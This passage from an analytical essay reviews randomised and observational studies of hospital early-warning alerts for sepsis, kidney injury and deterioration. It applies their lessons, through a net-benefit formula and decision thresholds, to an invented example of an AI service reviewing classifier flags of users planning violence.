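Clinicians tended to move sicker patients towards the display, presumably because they thought it would help. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 28 randomised trials, rates the Virginia trial at high risk of bias for this reason. An AI company that reviewed a random half of its flags would face the same problem if staff could move the most alarming cases into the reviewed half.

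### Kidney alerts and stronger responses to them

Another trial tested a simpler kind of alert, for patients who already had acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The condition causes no symptoms by itself, but software can detect it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. About 15% of hospital patients develop it, and doctors record fewer than half of the cases.

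*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of 6,030 patients with the condition at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. For half of them, an alert popped up when a doctor or anyone else who could write orders opened the patient's chart. The alert linked to a list of suggested tests but gave no advice about the individual patient.

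Within 14 days, 21.3% of the patients with alerts had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of those without. The confidence interval runs from a 7% lower risk with alerts to a 13% higher one, so this trial, unlike the two in St. Louis, makes a large benefit unlikely. In both groups, 8.9% of patients died.

The overall figure combined different results from teaching and non-teaching hospitals. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients with alerts died (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 without (8.6%). At the four teaching hospitals, the death rate was slightly lower with alerts, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Wilson and colleagues examined whether extra fluids, medicines, the type of clinician who saw the alert or the number of competing alerts explained the higher death rate, and found that none of them did.

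Wilson and colleagues think chance is an unlikely explanation. The death rate among similar patients at the two hospitals had also been 8.6% in the two years before the trial, so the control group's rate was not unusually low. But they regard the finding as a hypothesis for further research, which seems right. They had planned to compare individual hospitals but grouped them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results, and two hospitals can differ from four others in many ways. Adjusting for differences between the patients also reduced the excess risk of death from 82% to 58%. If the harm was real, alerts may have distracted staff from more urgent work or pushed them to treat patients who did not need it. The researchers had enrolled patients without asking their consent because they assumed that an alert carried minimal risk.

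Two further trials gave doctors more specific help. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, the alert concerned drugs the patient was taking that might damage the kidneys. In *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, a physician and a pharmacist wrote advice for each patient within an hour of the alert. The table sets their results beside those of the simple pop-up, with the alert or advice group first in each pair:

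| What doctors received | Patients | Change in care | Worse injury, dialysis or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up alert | 6,030 | Fluid drip ordered: 38.4% v 34.8% | 21.3% v 20.9% |
| Alert about a risky drug | 5,060 | Drug stopped: 61.1% v 55.9% | 23.1% v 25.3% |
| Advice from a physician and pharmacist | 4,003 | Advice carried out: 34% v 24% | 19.8% v 18.4% |

All three alerts changed what doctors did within 24 hours, but none clearly improved patient outcomes. The drug alert came closest, with a result just short of statistical significance. For every 100 patients, about five more had a drug stopped and about two fewer had a bad outcome. To account for that difference, stopping the drug would have had to prevent a bad outcome in about 40% of those five extra patients, yet only 25% of the control group had one. Part of the difference is probably due to chance or to some change in care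 not reflected in these figures.

In the advice trial, the physician and pharmacist wrote their recommendations before the computer determined whether the patient's doctors would see them. According to the website Rethinking Clinical Trials, doctors who never saw the advice carried out 24% of it anyway. So of every 100 actions recommended to doctors who received the advice, about 24 would have happened without the team, ten happened because of it, and 66 did not happen within the day.

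*Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients* (Churpek, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) tested an even earlier intervention. When a machine-learning model predicted kidney injury in a patient who did not yet have it, a kidney specialist examined the patient and spoke to the ward team within six hours. Among 180 patients, 42% of those who saw the specialist early developed kidney injury, compared with 36% of the rest, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial was too small to show whether early consultation affected deaths, and 164 of the patients were in the lower of its two risk groups. Ward teams were also less likely to follow the early specialists' recommendations than those from ordinary consultations. Clinicians reacted in much the same way to the sepsis tool described in *Tempo*, which warned them about patients who still looked stable.

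Kidney alerts look better in studies without randomisation than in randomised trials. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports that seven of ten non-randomised studies found better outcomes for patients, while three randomised trials had less favourable results. Comparing a hospital before and after it introduces an alert can credit the alert with improvements that were happening anyway. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with a total of 41,837 patients and found no association between alerts and lower mortality, though kidney injury was less likely to get worse in patients with alerts.

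### Better process measures, few fewer deaths

*Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) reviewed ten randomised trials, five of AI and five of other computerised decision support, with about 100,000 patients in all. Eight of the ten improved at least one process measure, such as how early staff recognised deterioration or how closely they followed a protocol, but only two reduced deaths.

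The eight-to-two count somewhat exaggerates the gap. A trial that tracks several process measures is more likely to see at least one improve, and detecting a change in deaths takes far more patients than detecting a change in what doctors order. Staff also watch intensive care patients constantly, so an alert adds less there than on a ward. Even so, a hospital could not have inferred from better process measures that fewer patients were dying.

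Yin and colleagues pooled the ward trials and estimated that alerts or displays based on predictive models multiply the odds of death by 1.22 (95% interval 0.61 to 2.31). The estimate comes from only two trials, Kollef's and the one in Virginia, so it adds little to them. Yin and colleagues caution against reading it as evidence that the systems do not work, since the interval includes both a large benefit and a large harm.

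### Whether a poor response explains the results

If Bailey and colleagues were right about the response, a hospital could keep its model and improve how staff respond to alerts. Their explanation is possible for both their own trial in St. Louis and the one in Virginia, because nobody knows how many St. Louis nurses phoned a physician, and Virginia staff could look at the display and do nothing. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports that, among patients with alerts, cardiac arrests were about half as common in those whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours as in the rest. That study was not randomised, however, and the two groups may have differed in ways that its statistical adjustments missed.

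The later trials count against the explanation, at least in its simple form. The response team in Kollef's trial was faster and better qualified than a charge nurse with a pager, and the kidney trials added expert advice and then a specialist at the bedside. None of these measures clearly reduced deaths or serious deterioration.

Still, these stronger responses changed care less than their descriptions suggest. In Kollef's trial, a nurse phoned the patient's doctors in only nine more cases per 100 with the alert than without it. In Wilson's trial, the pop-up led to fluid drips for about four more patients per 100. If those four were at average risk and fluids had fully protected them, the share of patients with a bad outcome would still have fallen by less than one percentage point. Wilson and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a fall of about five points. The trials are therefore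 evidence against these responses as staff carried them out, but they don't show whether a response that changed most patients' care would work.

The explanation could become impossible to refute, because after any disappointing trial someone can say that the response was the wrong one. To test it fairly, researchers would need to send the same alerts to two randomly chosen groups of staff with different instructions, and state beforehand which group should do better. None of these trials did that. Comparing the two St. Louis trials is a poor substitute, because they took place two years apart and the hospital made the response nurse a dedicated post between them.

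One possible reason outcomes did not improve is that medicine lacks an effective treatment for the patients' conditions. This is a good explanation for kidney injury, which Wilson and colleagues say has no proven remedy. It is less convincing for deterioration in general, which includes infections that antibiotics can cure, though some of the patients who set off alerts in St. Louis were probably dying of illnesses that no team could have reversed.

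Staff may also have already known that these patients were getting worse. The variables with the most weight in the St. Louis model were mostly vital signs that staff had measured and entered by hand in the previous four hours. A nurse who has just recorded fast breathing and low oxygen may not need an alert to recognize that the patient is deteriorating. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* cites studies in which clinicians' own judgement predicted deterioration at least as well as formal warning scores. In Kollef's trial, 42.5% of control patients got new antibiotics within a day of an alert that nobody saw.

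Bailey and colleagues also raise this possibility, but the study they cite for it is evidence against it. In that survey at a Belgian hospital, nurses had often been unaware that a patient was deteriorating before a fatal crisis, so they could have learned something from an alert.

Care may also have improved for the control patients. Calls to the rapid response team from the St. Louis wards rose from 121 in 2009 to 415 in 2012, and Kollef and colleagues believe that nurses had learned to ask for help sooner, which left less for the alerts to improve. The same nurses also cared for both groups in their trial. However, calls had already risen to 194 in 2010, before the first trial sent any alerts, so much of the increase may reflect a new team becoming established. Wilson and colleagues found no sign that the effect of kidney alerts shrank as doctors got used to them.

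False alarms do not explain much of the lack of improvement either. They were common in St. Louis, and nurses may have stopped taking the pages seriously, but in the first trial each ward received only about three alerts every two days. Wilson's trial is stronger evidence, because nearly every patient who set off a pop-up had kidney injury (laboratory errors accounted for 11 of the 6,030) and outcomes still did not improve.

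Small sample size matters most for Kollef's trial, which could have missed a worthwhile reduction in deaths. Bailey's trial could have missed a moderate reduction. Sample size is a poor explanation for the lack of improvement in the kidney trials, three of which had thousands of patients each.

A weak response could therefore plausibly explain the results of Bailey's trial and the Virginia one, but nobody has shown that it does. For kidney injury, the more likely reasons are that treatment does little and that alerts hardly changed the treatment patients received. To separate these explanations, researchers need to know what staff already suspected when an alert arrived and what they did next, but hospitals often record neither. *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* reports that the researchers had planned to record how staff responded to each alarm but had to give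 up because the ward's documentation was not accurate or timely enough.

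## Studies in which alerts were followed by fewer deaths or escalations

Several other studies of hospital alerts had better results, and one of them tested the Epic sepsis alert itself.

### The Epic sepsis alert with a pharmacist

MetroHealth, the hospital system in Cleveland, ran the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model silently in its emergency department for nine months before showing the alerts to anyone. *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, 2021) reports that, at a threshold of 5, the model caught 89.5% of the patients with suspected infection who went on to die or spend three days in intensive care, with a PPV of 27%. These figures are not comparable with Michigan's, which look far worse, because MetroHealth looked only at patients with suspected infection, who have a higher base rate of bad outcomes, and counted deaths and long stays in intensive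 care instead of cases of sepsis. The alert came before the first antibiotics in 53.6% of cases, which left time to speed up treatment.

From August to December 2019, the software divided emergency patients into two groups by the last digit of their internal ID number. When a patient in one group reached the threshold, the software displayed an alert on the board staff use to track patients and notified an emergency pharmacist. For the other group, it recorded the alert without notifying anyone. If staff suspected sepsis, the pharmacist helped speed up the blood tests, antibiotics and fluids, according to PSQH's *How to Use an Early Warning System for Sepsis*.

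*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared outcomes with and without the alert in 598 patients. Those with the alert got antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for those without it. Over the following 28 days, they spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, against 22.5 for the other group. The alert led to earlier treatment, but the two groups were about equally likely to get antibiotics and fluids.

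"Days alive and out of hospital" combines deaths, length of stay and readmissions. Patients with the alert did better on all three, but none of the three differences was statistically significant. Within 28 days, 17 of 285 patients with the alert died (6.0%), compared with 31 of 313 without it (9.9%). The 95% confidence interval for this effect runs from about 66% fewer deaths to 6% more.

It is also unclear how the alert helped. Doctors ordered antibiotics sooner after the alert, and nurses gave them sooner after the order, which fits the pharmacist's role. But getting antibiotics 42 minutes sooner seems a small change beside more than a day and a half of extra time alive and out of hospital. Across all the patients, the correlation between time to antibiotics and days alive and out of hospital was only −0.18, so differences in speed accounted for about 3% of the variation in outcomes. The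 alert may have helped in some other way, such as by making doctors watch these patients more closely, or chance may have enlarged the difference.

This trial is the closest thing to an outcome test of the alert that Wong and colleagues criticised, and it suggests that a model with poor accuracy at one hospital can still help patients at another. Tarabichi gives two plausible reasons for the difference. MetroHealth used the alert only in the emergency department, where it appeared about an hour after patients arrived. The trial also measured what the alert added to doctors' judgement, whereas the Michigan study tested the model alone. However, the control patients had neither the alert nor the pharmacist notification, so the trial doesn't show that the model was needed to summon the pharmacist. A nurse with a simple checklist might have done so just as effectively.

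*Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* reports a larger trial of sepsis alerts, which randomised 1,377 patients to have reminder pages sent to staff or withheld. The pages raised the share of patients who got the full set of recommended early care from 17.1% to 22.7%, but about the same share died with the pages (8.4%) as without them (8.3%). The trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit, because its result is compatible with anything from roughly 30% fewer deaths to 40% more.

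### A mediocre score with good results

Epic also sells a general deterioration score, the Epic Deterioration Index. It uses 31 measures from the patient's record, such as vital signs, laboratory results and nursing assessments, and gives a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

Epic's index is not especially accurate. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays at seven Yale New Haven hospital campuses. Epic's index came fifth, with an AUROC of 0.808 for predicting death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. The National Early Warning Score, which a nurse can work out by hand, reached 0.829, and eCART, a newer machine-learning score, reached 0.895. At thresholds that produced similarly few false positives, the PPV was 14.5% for Epic's index, 19.1% for the National Early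 Warning Score and 23.3% for eCART.

Edelson and Churpek hold a patent on eCART, and Edelson has a stake in the company behind it, so a hospital should want independent confirmation of eCART's advantage. They have no such interest in the National Early Warning Score. Their comparison of lead times also makes Epic's index look worse than it was. They report a median lead time of one hour for the index at the higher threshold, eight hours for the National Early Warning Score and 11 for eCART. But they entered a lead time of zero for every deterioration that a score missed, and Epic's index missed 46% of them. Its median is low mainly because of these missed cases, so it is a poor measure of how early the alerts came when there were any.

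Stanford Hospital nevertheless had good results with the index on four general medical wards. When a patient's score reached 65, the software alerted the nurse and the physician, who were supposed to meet, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps. The hospital did not require any particular treatment. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the alerts using regression discontinuity, which can estimate the effect of an alert without randomisation.

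The method relies on the threshold being arbitrary. A patient whose score peaks at 64.8 is probably about as ill as one whose score peaks at 65.1, but staff get an alert only for the second. Researchers plot the rate of bad outcomes against the score, fit one line to the patients just below the threshold and another to those just above it, and measure the gap between the lines at the threshold. Risk should rise smoothly with the score, so a sudden drop at 65 is probably an effect of the alert.

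Gallo and colleagues used the 963 patients, out of 9,938, whose highest score was within seven points of the alert threshold of 65. They estimated that the alert reduced escalations by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). An escalation meant a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. Their checks support the method. Patients' ages and other illnesses did not change abruptly at the threshold, and scores did not bunch on one side of it, as they might if staff had manipulated them. The same analysis found no significant gap among patients whose scores staff had never seen.

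But the estimate is fragile. When the researchers included patients who scored more than nine points from the threshold, the confidence interval included zero. When they added deaths to the bad outcomes, the reduction shrank to seven points and was no longer significant. Deaths alone hardly changed (0.4 points lower, with an interval from 6.4 lower to 5.6 higher). The result also applies only to patients who score near 65, so it is little guide to the effect on those who score 40 or 90.

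Fewer escalations might not mean that fewer patients became dangerously ill. The alert brought a physician into the discussion, and a nurse who already has a physician's attention has less reason to call the rapid response team. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the estimated fall was larger for transfers to intensive care (7.5 points) than for rapid response calls and arrests combined (4.1 points). Neither fall was statistically significant by itself.

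### What else changed at the New Jersey hospitals

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital system in New Jersey, sent the index's alerts to rapid response teams. Becker's Hospital Review reported in 2024 that RWJBarnabas chose these teams over bedside nurses and attending doctors to prevent delays and avoid adding to the ward staff's work. When a patient scored 60 or more, the software texted the team an alert with the main reason for it. Pennic (2026) reports in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* that the software sent no message if the patient was already receiving intensive or comfort care, or had set off another emergency alert in the previous six hours.

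The results, published in 2026, cover 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% of these patients before the alerts to 18.6% afterwards. Rapid response teams saw 37.5% of them, up from 25.3%, but transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

The before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the alerts caused the reduction, although Pennic writes that the study "proved" it. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*, warn that simultaneous events may strongly distort such studies of warning scores. Becker's Hospital Review says the alerts went live across the New Jersey system in March 2024, while its hospitals were still completing their move to Epic's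 electronic records. AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%* says the system had also introduced a sepsis alert and a process for learning from patients' deaths. Any of these changes could have saved lives without the index.

Death rates can also fall because the mix of patients changes. If nurses record vital signs more often after a hospital introduces alerts, the software may catch brief spikes in patients who are not very ill. More patients then count as high-risk, and a smaller share of them die, even if no patient does better than before. After the New Jersey researchers adjusted for differences in risk, the fall in the odds of death was 18%, compared with the 24% implied by the unadjusted figures. Adjusting for risk cannot remove the effect of a sepsis alert or a new records system introduced in the same period.

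The rise in team visits is also too small to easily explain the fall in deaths. After adjustment, there were roughly three fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients, while the teams saw about 12 more patients per 100. If the extra visits alone accounted for the fall, the teams would have had to save more than a quarter of the extra patients, yet only 23% of all high-risk patients were dying beforehand. The teams may have saved others by arriving sooner, or the extra patients may have been unusually ill. Rutgers Health reports that the researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness and the alerts.

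### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a programme at Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in northern California in which specially trained nurses monitored the alerts remotely. Ward staff did not see the scores, to spare them from alert fatigue. A remote nurse read the patient's chart and, if concerned, contacted the hospital's rapid response nurse. That nurse carried out a structured assessment and called the patient's physician, who could start a rescue plan, arrange palliative care, or both. The remote nurses then checked that staff had followed the procedure. Of the roles in these studies, theirs is the closest to that of a reviewer at an AI company, who also reads a record remotely and decides whether to involve someone at the scene.

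The model had an AUROC of 0.82. At the chosen threshold, it flagged 49% of the patients who deteriorated and produced one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

Kaiser introduced the programme at 19 hospitals in stages between 2016 and 2019. Among hospital stays in which a patient reached the alert threshold, the researchers compared 15,487 at hospitals that had the programme with 28,462 at hospitals that did not yet have it. After adjustment, patients in the programme were 16% less likely to die within 30 days of the alert (95% interval 10% to 22%). Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, put the reduction at three deaths avoided for every 1,000 eligible patients.

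This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. It compares hospitals using the programme with hospitals still waiting for it in the same months, so a general improvement in care would appear in both groups. Counting deaths for 30 days also includes patients who died after leaving hospital, whom the New Jersey figures omit. But Kaiser chose the order at random for only three hospitals. It scheduled the other 16 by geography and by when its implementation teams were available, and a hospital that was ready early may have been improving in other ways.

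Each participating hospital also had response nurses on duty at all hours, with no regular patients of their own. Their availability may explain some of the benefit. Edelson and colleagues point out that mortality was lower without any demonstrated improvement in the process of care, so it is hard to know what staff did differently.

### CONCERN and the missing response

The CONCERN trial is the only randomised study here that found a clear reduction in deaths. Its software calculates an hourly risk score from how often nurses check a patient and write notes, because nurses who sense that something is wrong tend to do both more than the rules require. Reliance on staff suspicions was a weakness in the Epic Sepsis Model, but in CONCERN the score alerts the rest of the team to what one nurse may have noticed.

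Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomised 74 units at four hospitals. On half the units, a green, yellow or red icon appeared beside each patient's name in the electronic record, where nurses and prescribers could see it. The icon did not interrupt anyone, and the trial required no particular response to it. The hospitals kept their existing rules for deteriorating patients on both sets of units.

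The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays and was published in Nature Medicine in April 2025, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. There were 181 deaths with the icon (0.55% of stays) and 265 without it (0.95%), according to NEJM Clinician. After adjustment, the risk of death at any given time was 36% lower with the icon (95% interval 22% to 47%). Stays were about 9% shorter. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more common, which Rossetti and colleagues take as a sign that staff acted sooner. The Stanford researchers, by contrast, counted a fall in such transfers as a success.

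The way the researchers counted deaths may exaggerate the benefit. They followed each patient only to the first bad event, so a patient who went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there counted as a transfer and not as a death. The adjusted figures imply about 100 fewer deaths and about 100 more transfers with the icon. If a fifth of the additional transferred patients died, the true reduction would be about 80 deaths, or 28% instead of 36%. This way of counting could explain the whole reduction in deaths only if nearly all of those patients died, which is very unlikely.

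The researchers also excluded patients who had an order against resuscitation, or for comfort care only, before any bad event. If the icon prompted doctors to discuss dying with patients earlier, this exclusion would have removed more of the sickest patients from the group with the icon, lowering its death rate without anyone living longer. The researchers don't report how often this happened. Despite these doubts, CONCERN is better evidence than the New Jersey study because it randomly assigned units to get the icon.

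### Whether a defined response explains the difference

Taj and colleagues reviewed nine studies of AI tools in use, four of them on sepsis and one on general deterioration. They conclude that the benefit seems to depend as much on how hospitals route and act on alerts as on the model's accuracy. If so, alerts should tend to succeed when they have a set response and fail otherwise. The table below adds Kollef's trial in St. Louis to the five studies with better results.

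| Study | Score accuracy | Recipient | Required response | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetroHealth | Sensitivity 89.5%, PPV 27% | Emergency staff and pharmacist | Pharmacist speeds up care if staff suspect sepsis | Randomised, 598 patients | Antibiotics 0.7 hours sooner; 1.6 more days alive and out of hospital |
| Stanford | Sensitivity and PPV about 20% | Nurse and physician | Meeting and checklist, no set treatment | Regression discontinuity, 963 patients | Escalations down 10.4 points; no clear change in deaths |
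| New Jersey | AUROC 0.81 for the same index at Yale | Rapid response team | Team assesses patient | Before and after, 23,132 patients | Deaths 23.1% before, 18.6% after |
| Kaiser | AUROC 0.82, sensitivity 49% | Remote nurse, then response nurse | Chart review, structured assessment, call to physician | Staged introduction, 43,949 stays | Risk of death 16% lower |
| CONCERN | AUROC 0.95 in development data | All nurses and prescribers on the unit | None | Randomised by unit, 60,893 stays | Risk of death 36% lower |
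| Kollef | Sensitivity 41%, PPV 15% in the earlier trial | Rapid response nurse | Response within 20 minutes | Randomised, 571 patients | Deaths 7.3% with alerts, 7.7% without |

MetroHealth, New Jersey and Kaiser fit the theory. CONCERN, which Taj and colleagues did not include in their review, does not. Fewer patients died on its units even though staff could ignore the icon. It is plausible that these hospitals already had rules for deteriorating patients and that a red icon led staff to follow them, since transfers to intensive care went up. But counting such rules as a defined response would not explain why alerts succeeded in some hospitals and failed in others, because most hospitals have them, including those where alerts failed.

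Kollef's trial in St. Louis is a weak counterexample of the opposite kind. The response to alerts was prompt and specific and deaths did not fall, but the trial had only 571 patients with alerts. With about 8% of patients dying, a trial would need around 13,000 such patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a 16% reduction in deaths, which is the reduction Kaiser's programme appeared to achieve.

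If CONCERN's result is sound, an alert can therefore work without a defined response. A defined response may still help, but nobody has shown that it is enough. Differences in accuracy don't explain the studies' different results well either, because the New Jersey hospitals reported a large fall in deaths with an index that did worse at Yale than a score nurses can calculate by hand.

Study design may explain as much of the pattern as the response does. Of the three studies that reported clearly fewer deaths, only CONCERN was randomised. Kaiser and the New Jersey hospitals each introduced a score, an alert and a response more or less together, so their results cannot show how many of these patients would have lived if the hospitals had strengthened their response teams without adding a score.

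## Calculating how many harms a reviewed flag prevents

A simple formula can show how the score, the alert and the response combine to prevent harm, and which is most worth improving. It works for chatbot users as well as patients.

### Multiplying the steps

Start with the number of true cases, N, among everyone the software monitors. The software flags a share s of them, which is its sensitivity. Someone would have acted on some of these cases anyway, so a flag can only make a difference in the remaining share, u. The reviewer acts on a share a of those, and the response then prevents the harm with probability e:

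harms prevented = N × s × u × a × e

Because the terms are multiplied, the result is zero if any term is zero. Each share also has to be measured among the cases that got through the earlier steps. Suppose reviewers mostly recognise users who have openly described a plan, and the police find these users easier to stop than others. Then e should be the success rate for the users reviewers recognise, and an average over all dangerous users would be too low.

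Acting on false flags does harm of its own. If reviewers act on a share f of F false flags, and each mistaken action costs C, then:

net benefit = (harms prevented × H) − (F × f × C)

H is the size of the harm, in the same units as C. *Method for evaluating prediction models that apply the results of randomized trials* has a similar formula for medical treatments, but that formula counts the drawbacks of treatment for everyone treated, including those who needed it. That suits a drug because its side effects don't depend on whether the diagnosis was right.

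### An invented example with one million users

In a hypothetical AI service with one million users, ten are planning violence and will carry it out unless someone stops them. The service's classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, so it flags nine of the ten and about 1,000 of the other users. Reviewers read all the flags. They refer 70% of the true cases to the police and 2% of the false ones, resulting in 6.3 correct referrals and about 20 mistaken ones. If nobody else would have stepped in and a referral prevents the violence 30% of the time, the system prevents about 1.9 attacks (10 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.3).

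For each attack prevented, reviewers read more than 500 conversations and report about 11 people who were not planning anything. The table changes one figure at a time:

| Change | Correct referrals | Mistaken referrals | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 20 | 1.9 |
| Classifier catches all ten | 7.0 | 20 | 2.1 |
| Specificity rises to 99.99% | 6.3 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Reviewers refer every true case | 9.0 | 20 | 2.7 |
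| Referral works 60% of the time | 6.3 | 20 | 3.8 |

Raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% prevents only 0.2 more attacks, while doubling the 30% success rate of referrals prevents 1.9 more. Sensitivity can rise by only a ninth, but the success rate could more than triple. If a classifier caught only a third of dangerous users, as the first Epic model did with sepsis at Michigan, better detection could help about as much as a better response. Higher specificity prevents no more attacks in this example but spares 18 people a mistaken report.

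The assumed 30% success rate for police referrals matters most to this result and is the hardest figure to know. Researchers doing similar calculations for hospitals often have to assume a success rate too. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* (Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel, 2021) assumed that a clinician's visit prevents 10% of hospital readmissions, and *Timing of 30-Day Hospital Readmission Risk and Its Implications for Clinical Utility* assumed a 20% reduction. If a police referral worked only 3% of the time, the same classifier and reviewers would prevent about 0.2 attacks, with the same 20 mistaken referrals. If families or the police already knew about some of the users and would have stopped three in ten of the attacks without the flag, the number prevented by flagging would fall from 1.9 to 1.3.

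### How sure a reviewer should be before acting

The formula describes the whole system, but a reviewer has to decide about one flag at a time. Call the probability that it is a true case p. Acting brings a benefit B if it is true and a cost C if it is false, so the expected benefit is p × B and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Acting is worthwhile if the first is larger:

pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C ÷ (B + C)

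The right-hand side is the action threshold, p*. In *Decision curve analysis revisited*, Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) derive the same threshold for medical treatment and note that it depends only on the ratio of cost to benefit, so neither needs an absolute value.

B depends on how often a referral prevents an attack. Suppose that preventing an attack does 100 times as much good as a mistaken referral does harm (C). If referrals prevent 30% of attacks, B is 30 times C and the threshold is 1 in 31, or about 3%. If they prevent 60%, the threshold is about half that. If they prevent only 3%, B is three times C, so the reviewer should be at least 25% sure. If referrals never work, no degree of certainty justifies one. A company whose referrals rarely work therefore has reason to refer fewer people, though it may be tempted to refer more in the hope of preventing something.

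Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) give a medical version in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. A drug reduces the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes a stroke or a serious bleed, either about as bad as a heart attack, in 1% of the people who take it. Patients should take it only if their risk of a heart attack is above 10%, because at 10% the drug prevents a heart attack in 1% of patients, the same share that it harms. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%.

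In the invented example, 6.3 of 26.3 referrals are correct, or 24%. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* gives the general rule that acting on a flagged group beats doing nothing only if the share of true cases in the group exceeds the threshold. The referrals easily pass this test at a threshold of 3% and narrowly fail it at 25%, even though the classifier and the reviewers are equally accurate in both cases. Even at the 3% threshold, the group may include people whose own probability is 1%, and the company would do better to leave them out.

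Fewer than 1% of the flags are true before review, but reading a flagged conversation does much less harm than calling the police, so a smaller share of true flags can justify it. Suppose that reading an innocent user's conversation does a fiftieth as much harm as a mistaken referral. Adding the 2% chance that the reviewer will refer that user brings the expected harm of a false flag to 0.04 of a mistaken referral. The expected benefit of reading a true flag is 21 times the harm of a mistaken referral (100 × 0.7 × 0.3), so reading is worthwhile if more than about 0.2% of flags are true. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* similarly argues that a model for rare medical outcomes can be useful despite a low PPV, and recommends judging models by net benefit.

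Vickers and colleagues calculate a whole model's net benefit as its true positives minus its false positives multiplied by p* ÷ (1 − p*). A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds, alongside the results of treating everyone and treating no one. People who disagree about the right threshold can then see whether they also disagree about the model. Rousson and Zumbrunn use decision curves to show that the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity can be a bad choice. In their data on 4,658 people, 30% of whom died of heart disease within 30 years, that cut-off was a risk of about 31%. Using it was worse than treating nobody for a doctor whose own threshold was much higher, and worse than treating everybody for one whose threshold was much lower.

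The threshold is also useful only if the probability compared with it is trustworthy. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a model's predictions by ten. The AUROC would not change, because the patients would stay in the same order, but a man with a 40% risk of aggressive cancer would be told his risk was 4% and might refuse a biopsy. Similarly, someone has to check whether about nine in ten users with a classifier score of 0.9 are dangerous before that score can be treated as a probability.

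Someone has to decide how many mistaken referrals are worth accepting to prevent one attack. In Vickers and colleagues' main example, a doctor who would accept ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer has a threshold of 10%, and the choice can reflect what the patient fears most, since the same patient faces both the biopsy and the cancer. With a police referral, an innocent user is harmed for the benefit of a possible victim. Neither can settle the trade-off for the other, so the company ends up choosing for both.

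### When there are more flags than reviewers can read

The example so far assumes that reviewers read all 1,009 flags. If they have time for only 200 and pick them at random, they will see about 1.8 of the nine true cases and prevent 0.4 attacks instead of 1.9. If they read the highest scores first and six of the true cases are among the top 200, they will prevent about 1.3. The classifier's ability to rank flags therefore matters more when time is short. If reviewers read the highest scores first, lowering the threshold to catch the tenth dangerous user would prevent no more attacks, because they would never reach his flag. If they read flags in order of arrival, the extra flags would take up some of their time and they would see fewer true cases. Singh, Shah and Vickers call the net benefit that remains under such limits the "realized net benefit" in *Assessing the net benefit of machine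 learning models*.

Mišić and colleagues simulated a limit of this kind with records of 19,331 surgical admissions at a Los Angeles hospital, 969 of which led to an emergency readmission. A clinician could see eight patients a day, chosen by one of four models. The table shows how many of the patients seen were later readmitted:

| Model | AUROC | Mondays only | Monday to Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
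| With laboratory results | 0.85 | 258 | 672 |
| Without laboratory results | 0.73 | 155 | 502 |
| LACE score | 0.74 | 91 | 456 |
| HOSPITAL score | 0.72 | 86 | 437 |

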